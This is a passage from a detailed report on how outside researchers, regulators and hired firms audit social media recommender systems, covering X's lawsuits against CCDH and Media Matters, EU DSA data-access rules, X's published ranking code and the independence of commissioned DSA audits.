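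X appealed. MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024) reports that X described its case as a "vanilla" breach of contract claim that the judge had turned into a defamation claim. X also argued that CCDH was not gathering news. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X calls CCDH an activist organisation that took and manipulated data to damage the company. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026, and Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists it as awaiting a decision.

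X is right that an accurate report doesn't excuse a breach of contract. But under its theory, an auditor who scrapes a few thousand posts and reports on them accurately could owe the platform the value of every advertising contract it loses as a result, and more important findings would lead to larger damages. Even if CCDH wins, other platforms could still sue auditors over costs that the data collection itself caused, or ask a court to order them to stop collecting data.

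### X against Media Matters

Four months after suing CCDH, X sued Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, in a federal court in Texas. Media Matters had published screenshots of advertisements for Apple, IBM and other large companies beside posts praising Hitler, and several of the advertisers stopped buying space on X. Unlike in the CCDH case, X challenged the report itself, claiming business disparagement.

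X objects to the design of the test. It says that Media Matters used an account that followed only extremist accounts and big brands, then kept scrolling and refreshing until the advertisements appeared where it wanted them. X alleges in the complaint, which Saleem quotes in *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, that this generated 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as the average user sees. Media Matters calls the suit frivolous and an attempt to bully critics into silence.

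X's chief executive had said that brands were "protected from the risk" of appearing next to such posts, and a single real example is enough to refute that. X's criticism would be a good one if the example were offered as an estimate of how often ordinary users see these pairings, because such an account shows almost nothing about that. The example becomes misleading if readers take it for a typical result. Stating how many times the account refreshed the page would remove most of the ambiguity, and would probably give a platform less to sue over.

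No court has decided who is right. In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Much of the dispute since then has been about where the case should be heard. O'Connor refused to move it to California, and in July 2025 an appeals court told him to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). The case was still in Texas on 23 April 2026, when the judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

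X is also suing in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters won an order barring the foreign lawsuits because X's own terms required disputes to go to court in California. The Ninth Circuit overturned it in December 2025 because Media Matters had been litigating in Ireland for more than a year without raising this point, according to MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025). By then, Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight. Most academic auditors couldn't afford that even if they were certain to win.

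### Privacy as a reason and as a pretext

Platforms that block researchers often point to Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, got about 270,000 people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook's API gave apps data about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The story came out in 2018, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty.

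The precedent supports the platforms to some extent. Kogan was a real academic at a respected university, so a researcher's credentials and promises are not enough to protect people's data. It also shows that one user's consent can expose the data of friends who never agreed. But Facebook gave Kogan the data through its official channel, without any scraping, and then failed to check what happened to them. The case is therefore a strong argument for limiting what researchers may collect and for supervising them, but a weak one for banning a plugin that copies advertisements.

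Scraping can do serious harm too. In 2021, the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million Facebook users turned up on a hacking forum. Scrapers had collected them by abusing a feature for finding friends, and the Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million for failing to prevent it. A platform can't easily tell from traffic whether a program belongs to a university or a criminal, so some of the bot detection that hinders auditors would exist even if nobody audited platforms.

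Platforms also restrict access partly to make money. Twitter began to charge for its API around the time that posts became valuable as training data for AI models. Privacy can't be the main reason for the price, because a customer who pays $42,000 a month gets access to the same posts.

There is also some direct evidence that platforms dislike auditors' findings more than their methods. In 2021 The New York Times reported that Facebook executives were unhappy with CrowdTangle because journalists used it to show how well right-wing commentators did on the site. Meta said it closed the tool because it gave an incomplete picture and a newer one was better. Breyer's ruling is stronger evidence about X, because the judge concluded from the company's own complaint that it objected more to the findings than to the methods.

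Facebook's privacy argument against the NYU researchers was weak, because the company could have asked them to remove particular data fields instead of disabling their accounts. Its privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch was stronger, because an Instagram feed is full of other people's photographs. But Facebook was still deciding whether research critical of Facebook could continue, and AlgorithmWatch had no affordable way to appeal.

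### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would take that decision away from the company by protecting researchers who follow certain rules. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms. It would have let journalists and academics scrape public data and use temporary research accounts for public-interest projects, as long as they protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt it.

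Other proposals would put the protection into law. An early draft of the US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, from 2021, covered automated collection, research accounts, and plugins used with the volunteer's consent. Senators from both parties have since reintroduced the bill, as Boutopoulou notes, but Congress has not passed it. In a report on the UK with Boutopoulou as lead author, a taskforce of researchers, regulators and funders recommends clearer guidance from regulators on scraping for public-interest research in the near term and a statutory safe harbour later.

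It is difficult to decide who should qualify for a safe harbour. A rule that protected every academic would have protected Kogan, while one that required a regulator to approve each project would be too slow for an audit of a breaking story. It would be more sensible to set conditions on how researchers handle the data, for example that they delete the names of private individuals and never pass on raw records. A safe harbour against lawsuits also wouldn't have saved the NYU researchers' accounts, because Facebook banned them without suing. The law would have to stop platforms from banning researchers as well. Platforms would then need some way to recognise protected accounts, which would also make it easier for them to cheat the audit.

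### Pressure from the US government

For several years, American politicians have targeted researchers who study platforms. In 2023, a Republican-led House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research amounted to censorship. The group lost its funding and leadership and wound down in 2024.

In May 2025, the second Trump administration's Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States would deny visas to foreign nationals who were "complicit" in censoring Americans. His examples were acts of government, such as fining platforms or threatening users with arrest. The policy then grew, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026). A cable to consulates in early December 2025 reportedly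 told officials to look for visa applicants who had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to try to find them ineligible.

On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the DSA, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month Rubio barred five people from the United States: the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, CCDH's chief executive Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. The official reasons included a report on hate speech and a petition to give researchers access to platform data. Ahmed was already a permanent resident, so Rubio declared him deportable.

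CITR, a coalition to which Ahmed's and Melford's organisations belong, sued in March 2026. The government argued that the coalition itself had suffered no injury, and that the policy applied only to people who help foreign governments censor Americans. The government's lawyer told the court that someone who merely advocates content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy." The court found that the government's actions didn't match that description, because the government hadn't connected the researchers and non-profit leaders on the list to any use of foreign state power. On 14 July the court suspended the whole policy, concluding that it probably violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a public debate.

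The policy had already affected research. Foreign members of CITR in the United States had skipped its Berlin conference for fear of not being let back in, and others had taken their names off its publications. CITR stopped holding events in the United States and shelved workshops on data access. The court accepted this as real damage, but it refused to bar the government from retaliating against members in other ways. According to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), CITR has asked the court to clarify its order.

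The FTC had meanwhile opened an investigation of Media Matters, which went to court to stop it. The agency has since settled. Media Matters' president told The National Memo that the FTC settled after it became clear that the agency had misled the courts, but this is only the winning side's account.

Ahmed has had less success than the coalition. In December 2025 a judge stopped the government from detaining him, but on 8 September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his lawsuit. *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports that Preska thought Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the protection in place for five business days so that Ahmed could appeal, and CCDH has asked for it to be extended, according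 to *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026) on its website. The July ruling doesn't protect Ahmed from deportation, because the court that suspended the policy left individual cases to be decided elsewhere.

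## What must platforms now hand over to outside researchers?

In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and comments. For data that only the company holds, such as records of what people saw in their feeds, they apply to a national regulator, which can require the platform to provide it. Researchers have obtained some usable data through the first route, but they have also faced long waits, and X received a large fine partly for failing to provide the required access. By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications under the second route.

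### Public data

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform, for instance for access to an API of public posts, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, keep the data secure, request only the data they need, and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU. They don't have to work at a university, so non-profits can apply too. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible.

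The platform also checks whether applicants meet the conditions, so a company can turn away its own critics, at least until the European Commission steps in. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) brings together some of the few figures on how platforms use this power. The acceptance rates come from the companies' own disclosures, and the waiting times from researchers who reported their experiences to the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project that tracks applications.

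| Platform | Accepted, second half of 2024 | Accepted, first half of 2025 | Average wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 34% | 76% | 32 days (13 cases) |
| YouTube | 33% | 61% | 13 days (3 cases) |
| X | no figure | no figure | 69 days (17 cases) |

The platforms may have become more willing to share data, or researchers may have learned to write better applications. The disclosures leave out the common reasons for rejection, so outsiders can't tell which.

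By July 2026 the tracker covered 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that in March the project's staff put X's rejection rate at about three quarters, though they may have left out applications that X hadn't answered. Researchers report to the tracker voluntarily, and its coordinator, LK Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is higher.

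Some applicants waited more than 200 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition*. Even at X's average wait of 69 days, an auditor who applies when an election campaign begins may get an answer after the vote. Many researchers never apply. In a survey for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), some hadn't heard of the access programmes, some objected to the terms and others had no use for the data on offer. Most of those who had applied were still waiting or had been rejected.

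According to the talk that Bruns describes, some platforms demand information that the DSA doesn't require and reject applications on grounds that the DSA rules out. Researchers who do get access often receive incomplete data, which they discovered by comparing it with scraped data.

In an audit of a feed, public data can show what the recommender could choose from. If news made up 3% of new public videos on TikTok but only 0.5% of what sock puppets saw, a lack of supply would be a poor explanation for why they saw so little. The comparison fails if TikTok's official data channel leaves out some of the news videos.

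Researchers can also use the DSA Transparency Database without applying to anyone. It lists platforms' moderation decisions in the EU almost as they happen (European Commission, 2025). However, the platforms write the entries themselves, and the database doesn't record ordinary ranking.

### The fine on X and the cases against Meta and TikTok

The Commission enforces these duties. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*) or accept binding commitments instead.

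In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, the first fine under the law. One breach was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. X's terms prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping, and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's advertising archive and its blue checkmark, which looks like proof of identity but can be bought by anyone.

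In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to give eligible researchers public data for free, screen applications faster and stop banning these researchers from scraping public data. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an external audit of them.

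The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised that the plan was insufficient. It considered the proposed changes partially adequate but objected to the audit arrangements. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after specifying several points that X must take into account. The Board's objection seems important, because a promise to screen applications faster means little unless someone checks the waiting times. The DSA40 tracker offers a rough independent check, since X's average wait should fall well below 69 days if X keeps its promise.

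Even if X keeps its promise, auditors who use sock puppets gain little. The promise covers the scraping of public data, and X could still ban the fake accounts they need to see a personalised feed.

The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reports its warning that this could hinder research into whether users, including children, see harmful content. On 30 November 2026 the Commission closed part of the Meta case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* describes binding promises on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but doesn't mention researchers, so the access part of the case appears to remain open,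 as does the case against TikTok.

### Non-public data

Article 40(4) could give auditors what they have always lacked, above all records of what a large and representative group of users saw. It needed detailed rules before anyone could use it. The Commission supplied these in a delegated act, which came into force on 29 October 2025. An application now goes through these steps:

1. The researchers apply through an EU portal. They need a separate application for each platform.
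2. They choose between the regulator in their own country and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The home regulator can give a first assessment, but the platform's regulator decides. For most large platforms, this is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland.
3. Within 80 working days, the regulator checks seven conditions. The applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The data must be necessary and proportionate, the purpose must be to study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge.
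4. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
6. The regulator rules on the proposed changes within another 15 days, and the platform then has to provide access.

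Researchers may have to wait almost five months before any data arrive. But they don't have to negotiate with the platform alone, and Klinger and colleagues stress that the platform can't simply refuse.

The first known decision was a rejection. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had affected the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch regulator and received the Irish regulator's decision on 19 February 2026.

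The application failed five of the seven tests. All three members of the team worked at universities, but they hadn't proved that they were researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more detail on commercial independence, data security, the choice of data and time period, and what the team would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared the application like a bid for research funding, to the standards that had won them grants before. They now regard applying as a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and security staff should help with from the start.

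The team blames itself for much of this, though regulators also published some of their guidance only after it had applied. But two of its three members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure and had helped write *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026), a study of which TikTok data researchers can use. A less experienced team would probably have done worse.

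Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a keynote that Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS gave at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September. Regulators had approved no applications by then, according to the keynote, and were going through several rounds of questions with applicants. By that date, 80 working days had passed since the Commission's count, so regulators must have rejected the 49 applications, sent them back for more work or missed the deadline. Projects that depend on this route, such as AlgorithmWatch's study of AI Overviews, were presumably still waiting for their data.

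Funding is a further obstacle. Klinger and colleagues point out that applicants must document their funding before they can get data, while funders often want to know that a project will have data before they pay for it. Publication may be difficult too. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that a contract may forbid researchers to share the data outside their team, including with journal reviewers, who then can't check the findings.

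### What counts as data?

The DSA never defines "data", and the platforms have tried to keep the meaning narrow. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined ten responses to the consultation on the delegated act, which together covered 15 of the then 25 very large platforms. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the term to mean only raw quantitative datasets, whereas X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that platforms shouldn't have to create new data for researchers, for instance by building software to record something they don't already record.

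Meta's objection matters most for audits of feeds. To learn whether Facebook holds back news, an auditor would want to know which posts the recommender showed a user and which it evaluated but left out. If Facebook deletes the list of rejected posts after a few seconds, Meta could say that the data don't exist. That is a fair point about past feeds, but the company could start keeping the lists for a small random sample of users at modest cost.

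The delegated act defines the data researchers can request more broadly than the platforms do. Its examples include users' engagement histories, records of changes to moderation, internal documents and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of its service to random groups of users. These tests may be the most valuable item on the list, because outsiders have struggled to separate a recommender's influence from users' own choices. A platform that has randomly given some people a different ranking for months already has the experimental data needed to do this.

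Researchers can ask for test results only if they know the tests exist. The delegated act therefore requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and APIs they already offered, while the fashion retailer Zalando lists the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. A vague catalogue makes it harder for applicants to show the regulator that the data is necessary, because they have to guess what the company holds and then justify each item.

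### Data protection

Researchers who receive data through either route must still comply with the GDPR, even for public posts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September. The guidelines have sections on advertising, recommender systems and minors but none on Article 40, so they are unlikely to settle how far a platform can cite other people's privacy to limit access.

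The EDPB wants platforms to present the feeds with and without profiling equally, and not to nudge people towards profiling. It also wants them to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has profiling turned off. Auditors could check this last point from outside with sock puppet accounts. They could turn off profiling on a set of new accounts, use some to watch only gaming videos for two weeks and the others to watch a mix, and then turn profiling back on for all of them. If the gaming accounts immediately received many more gaming videos than the others, the platform would seem to have kept a profile.

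### Britain and the United States

Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for data under Article 40 of the EU rules, but only to study risks in the EU. The audits of TikTok and X during the 2024 US election therefore couldn't have relied on it.

Britain has no equivalent in force. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create one, and the taskforce that proposed a safe harbour for scraping published its final report in September 2026. Boutopoulou illustrates why access matters with Meta's agreement, as part of a legal settlement, to set default time limits for American teenagers. The British government expects similar protections for teenagers in the UK, but without data, nobody outside Meta could establish whether these measures work.

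The taskforce recommends clearer rules on scraping, common standards for data donation and a new public body to act as an intermediary between researchers and platforms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The body would accredit researchers and help manage secure access to the data. That could spare each university the legal and technical work that proved too much for Goanta's team. It could also become a bottleneck, as the Irish regulator may already be for the EU.

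In the United States, platforms have no general duty to give researchers data. The stalled Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create one. In earlier versions of the bill, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed research projects.

### What X's code shows and leaves out

X's published code offers a partial test of how much it would help an auditor if a regulator approved every request, including one for source code. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the version X released in September 2025.

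The code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so the two researchers worked backwards. They started with the code that assembles the "For You" timeline and traced each decision to the parts of the system that supply it with information. For each piece of code, they first checked that the timeline could reach it, and kept tracing until they found the full explanation or reached something X hadn't released. They then sorted the components into four tiers.

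| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose part of their score |
| Interface only | That the code asks another system for a result | Labels from X's language model, Grok |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

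Most of the important decisions fall outside the first tier. Bekavac and Mayer count 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something missing from the release. One is the set of weights used to score posts. X's software multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction to a post by that reaction's weight and adds up the results. All 30 weights in the release are set to zero, and X fills in the real values when the system runs.

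Without these values, an auditor can't tell which of two posts would rank higher. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 3% and 1%. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, the ratio X gave in 2023, A scores 0.127 and B 0.30. If a reply counts only 5, A scores 0.105 and B 0.08, so A comes first.

The release discloses even less about the language model layer. When X switches this layer on, Grok attaches 13 kinds of information to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or low quality. Some of these labels can remove a post from the feed, but the release doesn't define them or include Grok's instructions. One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no sign in the release that it does. But if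 X turns on a logging option, the system records how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it has shown each user. The published code can't show what X does with those records.

Even if X published Grok's instructions and the model itself, auditors would still need the labels that X stored when it built people's feeds, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run.

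The code can also mislead auditors. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 timeline no longer uses these multipliers, but some of the old code is still in the release, so an auditor who searched for the word "verified" might report a rule that X has dropped. The newer code instead passes an author's paid status to the ranking model, which could use it to raise or lower a post's score, but people outside X can't tell which.

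All these findings are about the published code, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs it. The audit also didn't cover the rewritten recommender that X released in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer treat what they couldn't find out as a list of things to request under the DSA, which is probably the best use for it. An applicant who asks for the production values of 30 named weights can much more easily show why the data are necessary than one who asks for "the algorithm".

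### Asking for scores instead of code

*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023), by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann, proposes another kind of access, in which auditors query a platform's relevance scores. A recommender uses these scores to estimate how much an item will interest a user. The auditor supplies an item, such as a job advertisement, and a list of users in two groups, such as women and men. The platform runs its real model on each user and counts how many people in each group have scores within each range. It returns only these counts, with random noise added.

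The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person were missing from the data. A procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's presence, and for any set of possible results R,

P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[M(D′) ∈ R]

P is the probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals very little about that person.

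Suppose the list contains 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and the advertisement gets a high score for 3,000 of the women and 4,000 of the men. A standard way to reach ε = 0.1 is to add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count. That typically changes each percentage by only about 0.14 points, so the ten-point gap remains obvious. With 100 people in each group, the same noise would be about 14 points and could easily hide the gap. The privacy protection therefore reduces accuracy much more in small groups than in large ones. For one measure of fairness, Imana and colleagues calculated that an auditor would need at most 6.34 times as many users as without the protection, and about four times as many with typical settings.

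The protection also weakens with every query about the same people. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1, which means one person's presence can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. The platform or a regulator would have to limit the number of queries, and auditors would have to choose them carefully.

This method could answer some questions that X's code leaves open. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that a researcher ask X for the scores of matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and off. The difference would show how much that status matters to the model, without X having to reveal the model. The scores wouldn't explain the whole feed, because filters and other rules also determine what people see.

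The auditor would need a second source to detect cheating, as with any channel the platform controls. Plugins and sock puppets could provide one, because high-scoring items should usually appear near the top of the feeds they record. If regulators accepted Meta's view that platforms needn't create new data, a company could refuse such queries altogether, because it has no score for an auditor's test post until it runs the model.

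## Who does the auditing, who pays, and how independent are they?

The firms that carry out the yearly commissioned audits don't have to apply for data, because Article 37 of the DSA requires the platform to give them everything relevant, including data on its algorithms. But the platform chooses and pays the firms. Auditors who take no money from platforms mostly have to work from outside.

| Auditor | Access | Who pays | Legal force | Main incentive |
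|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firms, such as EY and KPMG | Internal documents, code and staff | The audited platform | The platform must publish the report and respond to its recommendations | Keep the client and avoid liability |
| Public units, such as the EU's ECAT | Whatever the regulator can legally demand | Taxpayers, or fees on platforms | Findings can lead to fines | Support the regulator's cases |
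| Campaign groups and newsrooms | Mostly black-box | Foundations, donors, some public grants | None | Publish findings that attract attention |
| Universities | Mostly black-box, with a right to apply for more in the EU | Public and private research grants | None | Publish new results |

### Auditors the platforms don't pay

The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville in 2023 to help it enforce the DSA. Because the Commission can order a platform to explain its algorithms and open its databases, ECAT can in principle check an outsider's finding against the company's own records. France has PEReN, a government office whose data scientists work for several regulators. A 2021 law lets PEReN scrape public data for experiments even if a platform's terms forbid it. In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom can require a company to run a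 test of its algorithm while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. These units have the best combination of access and independence from platforms, but they work on what their regulators need, and outsiders rarely see the evidence in ongoing cases.

Campaign groups can choose their own targets and publish within weeks. AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch rely mainly on foundation grants. The Markup started with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of the advertising site Craigslist, and now belongs to the non-profit newsroom CalMatters. No platform can fire such auditors, but they need striking results to attract attention and further grants, and this affects which tests they choose. Global Witness, for example, has submitted advertisements containing election falsehoods to see whether platforms would approve them, then withdrawn them before they ran. An approval proves that a filter failed, but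 a handful of advertisements is too few to show how often it fails.

Academics' salaries don't depend on a particular finding, but academics do rely on grants and usually take longer to publish. Some also work with the companies they study. Michael Wagner, the outside observer of Meta's 2020 election experiments, described the arrangement as "independence by permission". Companies can also hire academics as auditors. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, describes an audit commissioned by the hiring-software company Pymetrics. The researchers could publish freely but had agreed to notify the company of negative findings first. They cleared the software of racial and gender bias but did not examine whether scores in its games predicted job performance.

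### How hired firms tested recommender systems

The first commissioned audits under the DSA appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consultancy FTI audited X, and the smaller firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and to make any choice between versions of the feed "directly and easily accessible". Article 38 requires a version without profiling. The European Commission left the test methods flexible so that good practice could develop. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* shows that platforms supplied many of the definitions themselves as a result. The table combines its comparison with the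 one in *Beyond the Checkbox*.

| Platform and auditor | What "easily accessible" meant | How the auditor checked that users could change their feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find" entry points | Looked for the option in the interface |
| YouTube (EY) | No definition | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and inspected code |
| Pinterest (EY) | A pop-up at first, then two clicks in the settings | Inspected code and documentation |
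| Snapchat (EY) | Available to all users | Inspected code and documentation |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Blacked out in the published report | Examined the option's design, but couldn't confirm that it worked for the whole period |
| X (FTI) | No definition | Read public and internal documents |

EY audited four of these services but used different tests. Its YouTube test was the most convincing because EY looked at what the recommender did. But the published description gives no figures, and a feed changes between two visits anyway, so a difference alone doesn't prove that the setting caused it. FTI had planned more thorough tests of X's recommender but cut them back because the necessary experts weren't available.

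The auditors mostly followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. They inspected documents, watched procedures, questioned managers, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated procedures themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* points out that these techniques suit a system that stays the same until someone changes it. They are less useful for a feed that keeps adapting to its users.

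EY had also agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). Meta was responsible for interpreting ambiguous terms, so if it read a duty too leniently, EY could find that Meta complied without asking whether the reading was right. This is probably why EY didn't mention a problem that campaigners had complained about, which was that Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a non-profiled feed back to the profiled one. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users keep their choice.

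The large firms also said in their reports that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms. Holznagel calls this a white flag, which seems fair because EU rules require auditors to be able to audit algorithms and platforms to give them the data to do it.

### What the later reports show

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports available from the second round. Auditors gave a negative opinion on 6% of individual duties, down from 11% a year earlier. They gave no negative opinions on the recommender duties, down from between 13% and 25%, although many platforms still said too little about how they weight different parameters.

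The services may have improved, or they may have learned what documents their auditors wanted to see. Some of the results are hard to explain by the services' behaviour alone. Wikipedia received no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. The pornography site Stripchat received only positive opinions in 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat, Pornhub and two other sites were failing to protect minors. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* explains that the Commission considers it ineffective to let visitors simply declare that they are adults. The finding isn't final, and Stripchat's auditor had less to measure the site against because the Commission published its guidelines on minors only in July 2025.

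The overall verdicts are even less informative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative one. Google (2025) objects that its services met 94% of the audited duties, but that a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. The objection has merit, because a service with 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently would avoid a negative verdict only about 5% of the time.

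In their 2026 risk reports, most companies compare their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

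Pornhub's argument is plausible, since some users probably would go elsewhere. But FTI judged whether the platform's reasoning was good enough, instead of just checking that it had been written down. Critics had accused other firms of avoiding that judgment. The regulator's guidelines probably helped, because they describe age verification as a proportionate measure for adult sites, and an auditor who can cite the regulator's standard has less need to accept the client's.

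### The conflict of interest

An auditor that depends on a platform for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. X's change of auditor is the clearest example of this risk. In 2024 FTI gave X negative opinions on its duties to manage systemic risks, partly because X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender contributed to them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission's investigation might reach a different conclusion. It then hired the accounting firm BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. In the year of BDO's audit, KPMG counted no negative opinions for X on any individual duty.

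The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and nobody has shown that X did so to get a more lenient one. But Albert notes that BDO belonged to an industry group whose guidance recommended withholding opinions on many duties under investigation, so X could have predicted the outcome.

Defenders of the system can point to several safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not sell it any in the 12 months after. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Audit firms also have professional codes to follow and reputations to protect. Platforms seem rarely to replace auditors over negative findings. Around 16 of the first 19 services received a negative overall opinion, yet only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.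 Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after FTI gave a negative opinion on one of the platform's most sensitive duties.

These safeguards have gaps. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of the auditing firms already had relationships with the platforms. Each platform has to verify its own auditor's independence, following steps in the rules described in EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. One badly handled notification was enough to produce a negative overall opinion, so most of these opinions probably had little consequence for the platforms. X was the only service in the first round to receive negative opinions on systemic risk.

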